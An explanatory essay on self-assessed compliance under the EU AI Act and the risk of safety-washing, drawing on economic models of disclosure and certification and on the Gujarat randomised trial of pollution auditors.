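# Self-Assessed Compliance and Safety-Washing in AI Regulation

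## Who checks an AI system before it is sold, and what safety-washing means

Under self-assessed compliance, the company that builds a product decides whether it meets the law and then declares that it does. European product law has worked this way for decades with goods such as toys and electrical appliances. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, extends the method to most high-risk AI systems. These are systems in the categories subject to the Act's main safety and rights requirements, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Some US state laws on the developers of the largest AI models also rely on the developer's own account of its safety.

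This arrangement could lead to safety-washing, a term modeled on "greenwashing" for claiming more safety than the evidence supports. A company that assesses its own system and may advertise the result has an incentive to overstate the system's safety. Whether companies do so, and whether outsiders would catch them, are empirical questions. The answers depend largely on what the law requires companies to do before they sell a system.

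### Provider, notified body, market surveillance

EU product law divides the work of checking products between the provider, a licensed examiner called a notified body, and the state. The provider is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Before sale, the provider must ensure that the system undergoes a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing or certification company, that an EU state has authorised to carry out these assessments for providers. The provider chooses the notified body and pays its fees. Once products are on sale, public authorities check them through market surveillance.

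Most of those authorities are national, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, puts the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, in sole charge of certain systems. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, where the same corporate group made both the model and the system. Public officials usually examine an AI system only after its first sale, if at all.

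The CE marking is the visible result of this process. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, defines it as the provider's own indication that its system meets the requirements of the Act and of any other EU product law that calls for the marking. It does not mean that an outsider tested the system, that a regulator approved it, or that the product is better than a rival's, though people easily read too much into it.

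When a notified body is responsible for the assessment, its identification number must follow the CE marking and appear in any promotional material that mentions the marking. A buyer who knows this rule can tell from a CE marking with no number that the provider assessed the AI system alone.

### The self-assessment procedure, step by step

The AI Act calls self-assessment "internal control", and Annex VI sets out the procedure in four short points, one of them introductory. Suppose a small company sells a tool that ranks job applicants for employers.

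The company first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act. A quality management system is the set of written policies and procedures that control how an organisation designs, tests and monitors its products. For the ranking tool, it would specify who approves a new version, how staff handle training data and what happens when a rejected applicant complains. The Act scales these duties to the size of the company, and the 2026 amendments open a simplified version, previously limited to the very smallest companies, to all small and medium-sized enterprises. Because this check covers only the organisation, a company with exemplary procedures can pass it and still build a poor tool.

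Next the company examines its technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the Act's substantive requirements, which cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Annex IV's list of what the documentation must contain is demanding. It includes the general logic of the system, the origin of the training data, the testing procedures with signed and dated logs, the expected accuracy overall and for the specific groups on whom employers will use the tool, and the foreseeable sources of discrimination.

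In this step, the company reviews documents it wrote itself, and Annex VI does not require a new test of the system, so the assessment can miss gaps in the original testing. The company also chooses how to measure success, though it must justify that choice because Annex IV requires "a description of the appropriateness of the performance metrics". Our company might report how often the tool agrees with its clients' past hiring decisions. That figure could be high even if those decisions were unfair.

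In the last check in Annex VI, the company verifies that how it designed and developed the tool, and how it monitors the tool after sale, match the documentation. Monitoring after sale means collecting experience from use to spot faults that need correcting. The original Act required the Commission to impose a common template for monitoring plans. The 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

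Once the company has assessed its own system and found that it complies, it draws up and signs an EU declaration of conformity. This duty comes from Article 47 and Annex V, not Annex VI. The declaration identifies the system, states that the company issues it under its "sole responsibility", affirms that the system conforms to the Act, and gives the signatory's name and function. By drawing it up, the company assumes legal responsibility for compliance. The company must keep the declaration available for ten years and give authorities a copy on request.

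The company then affixes the CE marking and registers itself and the tool in an EU database. The entry describes the tool's purpose, briefly explains its inputs and operating logic, and includes the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. Annex VIII, which lists the contents of the entry, does not include the technical documentation or any test results. Outsiders can therefore see the conclusion of the assessment but not the evidence, which the company keeps to itself until an authority demands it.

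A substantial modification of the system triggers a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned for and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This exception is sensible because it avoids a full reassessment after every small update, but it also gives the provider a large say in when its own assessment expires.

Under Annex VII, the procedure for outside assessment, a notified body rather than the provider examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant to its task, the body gets full access to the data sets the provider used for training and testing. It can demand further tests, and must run adequate tests of its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers set during training). It can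 refuse a certificate, and it carries out periodic audits. A certificate for an Annex III system lapses after four years at most unless the body reassesses the system and extends the certificate.

Annex VII also gives some protection against shopping around. A provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must inform one another of refusals. The provider still chooses which notified body to apply to first.

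### Which systems take which route

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, the provider follows Annex VI and no notified body takes part. These seven are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider may hire a private auditor, but the Act gives the result no legal effect.

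Article 43 empowers the Commission to move these seven areas, in whole or in part, from self-assessment to assessment by notified bodies. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how effective self-assessment is at preventing harm and whether notified bodies, which are in short supply, have the capacity to take on the work. The Act therefore leaves open how effective self-assessment is.

The remaining area of Annex III, biometrics, covers remote identification of people (by their faces in a crowd, for instance), sorting people by bodily features, and emotion recognition. A provider of these systems may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can write when standards are late or inadequate. If neither exists, or the provider has applied the standard only in part, a notified body must do the assessment. For systems that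 police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Different rules apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts. Such a system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of the product, or is itself the product, and if the product's own legislation requires third-party conformity assessment. The 2026 amendments state expressly that a notified body does not always examine these systems. Some product laws let a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards choose self-assessment. The manufacturer keeps that choice when high-risk AI is involved, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's substantive AI requirements. Machinery is now treated separately, and its AI requirements will come through the EU's machinery regulation.

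A provider may also be able to avoid the whole procedure. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the Annex III areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions. It must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a human has already done, detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people.

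The provider makes this judgement itself. Software that sorts application letters by language would plausibly qualify as a narrow procedural task, but a tool that ranks applicants by predicted job performance should not, because making that prediction from personal data is a standard case of profiling. A vendor could still describe its ranking tool as "preparing the file" for a recruiter, and nobody outside the company has to agree before the tool goes on sale. The provider must write down its reasoning, show it to an authority on request, and register the system.

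The European Union's amending regulation kept this registration but shortened it. The entry still names the provider, the system and its purpose, and shows which of the four conditions the provider relies on. It no longer includes the short summary of the provider's grounds or the list of countries where the system is on sale. The stated justification is that a shorter entry is proportionate because these systems pose no significant risk. This assumes that the provider has classified its system correctly, which a reader of the register might want to check. Regulators can still request the full reasoning, but journalists and rejected applicants can no longer read even a summary of it on the register.

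| System | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, seven areas including hiring, credit and education | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI as a safety component of a regulated product, or as the product | As the product's own law requires; sometimes the manufacturer alone | 2 August 2028 |
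| Annex III system that its provider judges not high-risk | Nobody; the provider records its reasons and registers the system | 2 December 2027 |

### A regime that has not started

The dates in the table are recent. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Parliament and the Council signed the amending regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It delayed the start for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities.

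The delay covers the classification rules, the substantive requirements and the provider's obligations. As of December 2026, no provider has to assess a high-risk system, so no AI system has yet gone through the EU's self-assessment as a mandatory process, though some companies have surely rehearsed it. A vendor that now advertises a hiring tool as meeting the Act's high-risk requirements is describing preparation for duties it does not yet have.

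A system already on sale before the start date stays outside the regime until its design changes significantly. Under the amendments, if the provider has lawfully sold a single unit of a given type and model before that date, later units of the same design are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but for many products already in use the practical date will be later. Direct evidence on how well self-assessment works for AI is some years off, so for now the evidence has to come from related cases.

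### Standards and certificates

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, cited in the EU's Official Journal, that providers may follow to meet a legal requirement. A product that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the requirement the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. This is a large benefit for a company assessing itself, because the standard turns a vague legal phrase into a list of things to do.

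The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations that wrote it, announced its publication in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took legal effect later, becoming applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026 after the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

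Smith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, while the standard was still a draft, that EN 18286 was expected to confer a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. That helps with the first check in Annex VI, of the company's procedures, but it creates no presumption that a particular tool is accurate, robust or fair. Nor would it allow biometric providers to assess themselves, since they need standards for the substantive requirements. If EN 18286 were still the only standard cited in December 2027, and the Commission had written no common specifications, every new biometric system in Annex III would need an outside assessment.

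Standards strongly influence what "compliant" means in practice, so it matters who writes them and who can observe the process. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this issue with the Commission, which requests the standards from standards organisations.

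Many companies already hold a different document, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. A certification company visits the organisation, examines its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI, and issues a certificate if they meet the standard. Even a real check by an independent auditor covers the organisation's way of working, and the auditor can complete it without measuring how any one product performs. A product assessment determines whether a particular version of a tool meets the requirements for a particular purpose. According to Smith, the AI Office pointed out in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 does not completely match the AI Act as adopted, so the certificate gives no presumption of conformity even on quality management.

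### What counts as safety-washing

Safety-washing is presenting a product or company as safer than the evidence supports, through false statements or true but misleading ones. The true but misleading ones probably matter more in practice. Suppose our recruitment company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and prints "independently certified AI" in its brochure, next to a picture of its ranking tool. The certificate is genuine, and an auditor did visit. But nobody outside the company has tested whether the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, and an employer reading the brochure will very likely think somebody has.

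Compliance marketing is the use of certificates, declarations, audits or legal compliance as a selling point. It is not wrong in itself, since a company that has done careful work should be able to tell its customers. It becomes safety-washing when it leads readers to infer more than the documents support.

The AI Act provides a limited legal check on marketing claims. Its definition of a system's intended purpose includes uses the provider describes in "promotional or sales materials and statements", and the provider has to assess the system for its intended purpose. If a company promises uses in a brochure that it never tested, its assessment must therefore cover those uses too.

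Under this definition, safety-washing depends on whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A company that calls its tool "proven fair" without ever testing it is safety-washing, even if its managers sincerely believe the claim or the tool later turns out to be fair. This makes the definition practical to apply, because outsiders can compare a claim with a test report but can seldom establish what managers privately believed.

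An honest error is not safety-washing. Suppose the company carefully tests its tool on the records of several thousand applicants, finds no gap between men and women, and publishes only that result. A year later, a gap appears among older applicants, too few of whom were in the records. The product was worse than the company had thought, but the company claimed no more than its evidence supported.

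Unlike safety-washing, fraud requires deliberate deception, usually for gain, and isn't limited to claims about safety. If the company invents a test report to win a contract, it commits both. The "independently certified" brochure would be much harder to prosecute as fraud, because every word in it is accurate.

AI washing means exaggerating a product's use of AI or the AI's capabilities. If the recruitment company advertised "deep learning" while clerks sorted the applications by hand, that would be AI washing even if the company made no claim about safety. AI washing can overlap with safety-washing. For example, a false claim that software spots tumours more reliably than a radiologist exaggerates the software's capability and hides a danger to patients.

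A serious objection to the concept of safety-washing is that safety has no agreed measure. An auditor can check for greenwashing by comparing the tonnes of carbon dioxide a company claims to emit with the tonnes it actually emits. For the ranking tool, safety might mean overall accuracy, equal error rates between groups, resistance to tampering, or a recruiter's ability to overrule the result, and a tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. It can even pass one reasonable measure of fairness and fail another. On this view, an accusation of safety-washing may be no more than a disagreement about what safety is.

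This argument is right about the broadest claims, since nobody can show that "trustworthy AI" overstates the evidence by thirty per cent. It is much weaker against specific claims, which tend to be the ones that persuade a cautious buyer. "An outside laboratory tested this version" is either true or false, and so is "error rates differ by less than one percentage point between men and women", once the company has named the data and the type of error.

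The lack of an agreed measure is also a problem for self-assessment. If several measures are defensible, a provider can choose the one that flatters its system and report the result truthfully. Standards could limit that choice, but the one harmonised in October 2026 covers procedures and leaves product measurement to others.

### The claim under test

The case against self-assessment comes down to three premises.

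1. Providers that assess themselves have reason to overstate. A favourable result lets them sell, while much of the harm from a wrong result falls on other people, such as applicants who never learn why a tool rejected them.
2. Buyers and authorities cannot tell an inflated declaration from an honest one. The buyer sees a CE marking and a signed statement. The authority can demand the documents behind them, but it has to know which of many systems deserves its attention.
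3. Outside checking would do better. This requires that an examiner can detect what the provider missed or hid, and also that an examiner whom the provider has chosen and paid will report it.

The argument for third-party verification needs all of these premises to hold. If providers gain nothing by overstating their compliance, there is little to fix. If buyers can see through inflated claims, providers who make them will lose sales without help from the law. And if outside examiners do no better than the provider, safety-washing may be common, but third-party verification would still be the wrong remedy and could make things worse by falsely reassuring buyers.

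Defenders of self-assessment consider it adequate when it is backed by liability and inspection. They argue that a provider knows its system better than a visiting examiner can. The provider signs a declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility, must keep it available to the authorities for ten years, and faces fines if it proves wrong. Defenders also argue that inspectors need not visit every company, because a credible chance of a visit keeps most of them honest, and that self-assessment spares small companies a cost they are the least able to afford. This approach depends on inspectors, and the European Union cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties until December 2027.

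## Economic models of false claims and lenient certifiers

Buyers who cannot tell an inflated declaration from an honest one have no reason to pay more for the honest one. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed the consequences with the example of used cars. Suppose the values of cars to their owners are spread evenly between €0 and €2,000, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If everyone could see quality, every car could be sold at a gain to both sides. But if buyers see only a price of €1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth €500 on average to their owners and €750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay €1,000. A lower price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then stop selling too. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody trades.

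Akerlof counts the honest business that dishonesty drives out as part of its cost, along with the money that cheated buyers lose. For example, a company that skips testing its hiring tool on older applicants can undercut a rival that paid for the test if employers cannot tell which tool was tested.

Akerlof's argument fits AI safety imperfectly. His buyers know the average quality and pay accordingly, whereas safety-washing works best on buyers who overestimate what they are getting. Akerlof's buyers also care about quality because they will drive the car. An employer doesn't suffer most of the harm from an unfair hiring tool, and might not pay extra for a fair one even if it were clearly labelled. In that case the market would not collapse, and vendors would continue to sell unfair tools.

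Akerlof also described institutions that counteract the problem. Guarantees shift the risk to the seller, brand names give disappointed customers a way to retaliate, and licensing sets a minimum level of skill. Guarantees and brands work only if the buyer eventually notices the defect, and a faulty gearbox is easier to notice than a biased ranking.

### Hiding bad results without lying

A careful company could try to stand out by publishing its test results. If publishing is free and outsiders can verify the results, competition should in theory force the others to publish too. The company with the best results publishes them, buyers assume that the silent companies are worse, the next best publishes to avoid that suspicion, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, trace the argument to papers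 published between 1978 and 1981 and explain that it requires every seller to know its own quality. If some sellers have never tested their products, a seller with bad results can keep quiet and pass for one of them.

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models this excuse. It defines greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social performance while withholding the bad, so that the company looks better than it is. The firm in the model has two activities, each of which may succeed or fail, and its manager may or may not learn each outcome in time to report it. The manager can withhold a result but cannot lie about it. If the firm reports a success and is silent about its other activity, an activist investigates. With some probability, the activist proves that the manager hid a known failure and punishes the firm, for example through a boycott.

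Suppose our recruitment company tests its tool for a gap between men and women and for a gap between age groups. Each passed test adds 1 to the tool's value, and a failed test adds nothing. Each test has an even chance of a pass, and the company has an even chance of knowing each result when it writes its brochure. In this case, it knows that the tool passed the first test and failed the second. If it publishes both results, buyers value the tool at 1. If it publishes only the pass, they value it at about 1.33, even if they expect every company in this position to hide the failure. This is because two thirds of the companies that report a single pass have no second result, and buyers cannot tell which ones. Buyers therefore overpay for this tool and underpay for the tools of the companies that have no second result.

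Penalties change this. In the example, the company stops hiding failures once the expected penalty (the penalty times the chance of incurring it) exceeds half the value of a passed test. But some firms react to a heavy penalty by publishing nothing. When the penalty is large enough to stop greenwashing everywhere, a firm with one known success and one known failure publishes both if its chance of success on each activity was below 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance that the manager knows a given result. Otherwise it publishes neither. If θ is one half, the cut-off is about 67%, so a firm with a 50% chance of success publishes both results and a firm with an 80% chance publishes neither. Outsiders already expect the better firm to succeed, so reporting the failure would lower their opinion of it much more than reporting the success would raise it.

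If θ rises to 90%, the cut-off rises to about 91%, and the firm with the 80% chance now publishes both results because it can no longer plausibly claim ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments have a reason to promote environmental management systems, which give managers better information, because firms in the model gain nothing by adopting one voluntarily. The same reasoning supports the AI Act's compulsory quality management systems and testing records. An employer who knows that the provider must have tested the tool can ask for the results and draw conclusions from a refusal.

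The model is simplified: it assumes that firms cannot lie and that the activist follows a fixed rule, and it leaves out decisions about how much to spend on improving performance. Selective disclosure does occur in practice. Lyon and Maxwell cite a voluntary US programme in which electric utilities reported cuts in greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2003 while their actual emissions rose. The rules let a company report its successful projects and omit its total emissions. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) describes later research that broadly supports the prediction about penalties, finding that outside scrutiny was a key influence on whether companies disclosed selectively.

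### When a fine is enough

Signing a declaration of conformity that the provider knows to be unfounded goes further than selectively withholding information. A provider that cares only about money will sign if its gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it.

Article 99 of the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, sets the maximum fine for breaching a provider's obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a false declaration is worth €2 million to the provider in extra sales and saved testing, a €15 million fine deters it only when the probability of receiving that fine exceeds 2/15, or about 13%. For that to happen, an authority has to pick this system out of many, find the fault, prove it and impose the maximum. If the fine would in practice be €5 million, the probability has to exceed 40%.

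For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is whichever amount is lower. A firm with a turnover of €5 million therefore faces a fine of at most €150,000, so a violation that gains it €2 million is profitable even if the authority is certain to catch it.

The 2026 amendments extended the lower maximum fine to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized enterprise. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €3 million. The European Union argued that small mid-caps should be treated more like smaller firms because they face similar administrative burdens. That is a reasonable argument for reducing paperwork but a weaker one for lowering fines, which an honest company doesn't expect to pay.

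| Provider | Maximum fine | Probability needed to deter a €2 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm, turnover €5 million | €150,000 | No probability is high enough |
| Small mid-cap, turnover €100 million | €3 million | 67% |
| Larger company, turnover up to €500 million | €15 million | 13% |
| Larger company, turnover €10 billion | €300 million | 0.7% |

For any small firm, a false declaration worth more than 3% of annual turnover is profitable even when detection is certain, so the result does not depend on a gain of €2 million, which may be implausibly large for a firm that sells €5 million a year. For a start-up with a single product, permission to sell that product may be worth nearly all of its turnover. The maximum fine for misleading an authority that asks questions is lower still, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The lower figure again applies to small firms, which makes it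 €50,000 here. When authorities set a fine, they must consider the financial benefit the company gained, but they cannot exceed the maximum to recover it.

Besides a fine, a provider can face withdrawal or recall of its system. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall returns the system to the provider or disables it for customers who already have it. Suppose a recall would cost the small firm €4 million in refunds and lost future profit. With the fine, its total loss would be €4.15 million, and a 48% chance of getting caught would now deter it. A company with one product probably fears a recall far more than the fine, while a large company with fifty products probably fears it far less. A later recall also deters less, because a firm caught after three years has already had three years of sales.

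The 3% cap on fines does not apply to civil liability. Article 110 also adds the Act to the list of EU laws that approved organisations can enforce through collective actions for consumers, which helps people whose individual losses are too small to sue over. But somebody has to suspect that the system harmed them. Rejected applicants usually receive only a polite email, so they are less likely to suspect harm than a driver whose brakes have failed. Damages far beyond a small company's assets also add little deterrence, because the company can go bankrupt before it pays.

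The case for self-assessment is therefore stronger for large companies than for small ones. Even a modest inspection rate makes lying not worth the risk for a large company. Fines deter small companies least, and those are the companies that self-assessment is supposed to relieve of costs.

### Why paying an outsider may not help

Outside examiners may not make up for weak fines, because they are often businesses paid by the providers they examine, and they may not profit from telling the public much.

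*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that under certain conditions a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard. Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, spread evenly, and sellers know what theirs are worth. The certifier sells a certificate to everyone who applies. If buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, each seller will pay up to 50 for the certificate, because certified products sell for the average, 50. The certifier collects almost 50 from every seller, and buyers learn nothing. It needs to do very little testing, because sellers are paying to avoid buyers' suspicion. If it published each product's exact quality instead, the weaker sellers would stay away. Its best fee would be 25, which only the better half would pay, so it would earn an average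 of 12.50 per seller.

This result depends on the assumptions that quality is fixed and that sellers already know it. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when producers choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to invest. Asseyer and Weksler assume that sellers do not know their quality, and reach a nearly opposite conclusion. In their model, the profit-seeking certifier offers a precise certificate at a price that only some sellers pay, while a regulator who wanted an informed market would choose a less precise certificate that more sellers would buy.

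A pass/fail certificate is poor evidence that the certifier is lenient. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, note that certifiers who award pass/fail labels typically keep the exact test results confidential, but find that coarser grades can inform the public better than exact ones because more sellers agree to take part. Asseyer and Weksler compare the US Energy Star label, a coarse energy-efficiency grade that covers 96% of the dishwasher market, with finely graded credit ratings, which only about half of US municipal bonds carry.

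The certifiers in these models reveal little, but they don't lie. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) allowed for lying. They were trying to explain why rating agencies had given top marks to so many of the financial products that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. In their model, the company selling an investment asks an agency for a rating, sees it, and pays only if it wants the rating published, so an agency that gives a bad rating earns nothing. But an agency that inflates a rating risks its reputation, because investors will ignore it if the investment defaults and they discover that it knew the risk. The agency inflates its rating when the fee is larger than the expected loss from a damaged reputation. Inflation is more likely when defaults are rare and when many investors take ratings at face value, since sellers will then pay more for a good one.

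Shopping around creates a bias even if every agency is honest. Suppose an honest agency wrongly passes a bad product 20% of the time. If the seller tries two agencies whose errors are independent and publishes only the better result, the bad product has a 36% chance of passing. With three agencies, the chance is 49%. Bolton and colleagues find that this bias can make two truthful agencies serve the market worse than one truthful agency, though still better than one that inflates its ratings.

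Lizzeri, by contrast, found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. The results differ because the models rest on different assumptions about certifiers and buyers. Lizzeri's certifiers commit to a disclosure rule and keep to it, and his buyers draw the right conclusion when a certificate is missing. Some investors in Bolton and colleagues' model don't consider that the seller may have withheld other ratings. If all investors were sophisticated, the seller would gain nothing by shopping for ratings. Employers buying their first AI hiring tool seem closer to the trusting investors, although a large employer with its own technical staff may not be.

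Reputation probably restrains AI certifiers less than it restrains rating agencies. A default is public and has a date, whereas a ranking tool can unfairly reject people for years without a recognizable failure. The AI Act does limit shopping among notified bodies and expose those bodies to fines, but it has no equivalent rules for the private audits that companies buy for marketing.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that sellers pay before they see the rating, that agencies publish every rating they produce, and that a regulator oversee the agencies' methods. Payment in advance removes the agency's incentive to inflate ratings, but a seller can still hide a bad rating unless publication is compulsory. An agency that has already been paid may also not work very hard, which the regulator's oversight is meant to address. Researchers can test directly whether changing how auditors are chosen and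 paid makes them more truthful, as economists did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Empty compliance without bad intent

In most of these models, someone knows how good the product is, and problems arise when they benefit from hiding it. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, described how compliance can become empty even when nobody hides anything. Her 1992 article on US civil rights law, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, starts from the fact that the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers therefore had to work out what the word meant and measure their own compliance. They responded with visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) extends the argument to the courts, where judges came to treat the existence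 of these structures as evidence of compliance without looking hard at whether they worked.

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, argues that auditors who cannot examine everything an organisation does examine its system of internal controls instead. In Power's account, organisations then reshape themselves to produce records that auditors can check. The audit becomes a ritual that reassures everyone involved but may not establish whether a hospital treats its patients well or a factory is safe.

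These accounts predict that sincere companies will also produce empty compliance. Everyone at the recruitment company might believe in the work, and the company might appoint a fairness officer, train its staff and document every meeting, but never measure whether older applicants do worse. Advertising the tool as fair would still be safety-washing, even though nobody there has a bad result to hide.

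The remedies therefore differ. A larger fine gives a company less reason to hide a failed test. A sincere company will probably respond to the larger fine by producing more documents, which an outside auditor will honestly approve. A legal requirement that specifies what companies must measure would help.

The two approaches differ most directly over management systems. Lyon and Maxwell's case for making these systems compulsory depends on the assumption that they improve what managers know about results. Power's argument implies that they may mostly record that people followed procedures. Both could be right about different companies, and an inspector could find out which is true of a given company by asking for its error rates. The question matters in practice because EN 18286 carries a presumption of conformity.

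The sociological accounts have their own weakness, which is that a critic can call almost any procedure symbolic, and nobody can disprove the charge without measuring outcomes. A fairness officer hired for show may also do the job well.

### When self-assessment should work

These models can show that an outcome is possible and in which direction it shifts when a fine or a fee changes, but they cannot show how common safety-washing is. Akerlof chose the car market because it was easy to understand, "rather than for its importance or realism", and the figures in the examples above are invented. Conclusions about competition between certifiers differ because the models assume different kinds of buyers.

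These economic models give reasonably clear conditions under which self-assessment should work. Providers must actually have tested their systems, and buyers must know this, so that they hold it against a provider if it publishes no results. Outsiders must be able to verify the results providers publish. Buyers must care about the harm, or the law must make the provider pay for it. The expected loss from a false declaration, counting fines, recall, damages and lost customers, must exceed the gain. The sociologists would add that the law must specify what to measure.

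A large company comes close to meeting all of these conditions if it sells to expert buyers and its product's failures are obvious. In that case, an outside assessment might add little except cost. A start-up selling a hiring tool to small employers meets few of the conditions, yet the AI Act lets both companies assess their own compliance.

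## Experiments on auditors and on people who see safety labels

The models of lenient certifiers predict that auditors will go easy on clients that choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They checked the auditors' reports by having other people measure the same pollution again.

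### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, a court order required the more polluting plants in Gujarat to file an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited three times a year, sampled the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The plant hired and paid the auditor, under rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification. Plants reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

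The trial covered all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover real sampling.
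3. Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check, divided it by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, and averaged the results into a score. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

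Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The table compares the two sets of measurements. "Dust" means the fine particles in boiler smoke, and "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
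| All readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors in the ordinary system overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The reform cut that to about 5 points, a fall of 81%. Auditors in the ordinary system also understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average. For one common measure of water pollution, an error of that size is about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit. The reform removed nearly 70% of this understatement.

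Plants switching on their filters only for audits would not explain the dust readings. This probably happened sometimes, since auditors arranged their visits in advance and back-checkers did not. But a plant that cleaned up for a day would have no reason to land so reliably just under the limit, while an auditor inventing a plausible number would have reason to choose one there. Auditors in the reformed system also arranged their visits in advance, and most of the gap between their readings and the back-checkers' disappeared anyway.

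The reform changed how individual firms reported and did not just attract more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed rules.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at the plants. Plants in the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those in the ordinary group. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to tell from chance. A few very dirty plants in the ordinary group account for much of the overall difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had bad records before.

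The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, since most of the improvement came from plants that had been far above it. Those plants improved most because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or had its electricity cut off, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution because plants had reason to fear the regulator, and better auditing might not have made the water any cleaner in a place where the regulator ignored the reports.

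### Which part of the reform worked

Random assignment of plants lets the researchers attribute the difference between the groups to the package as a whole. They cannot tell which part mattered, because every plant in the reformed system got all the parts together. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

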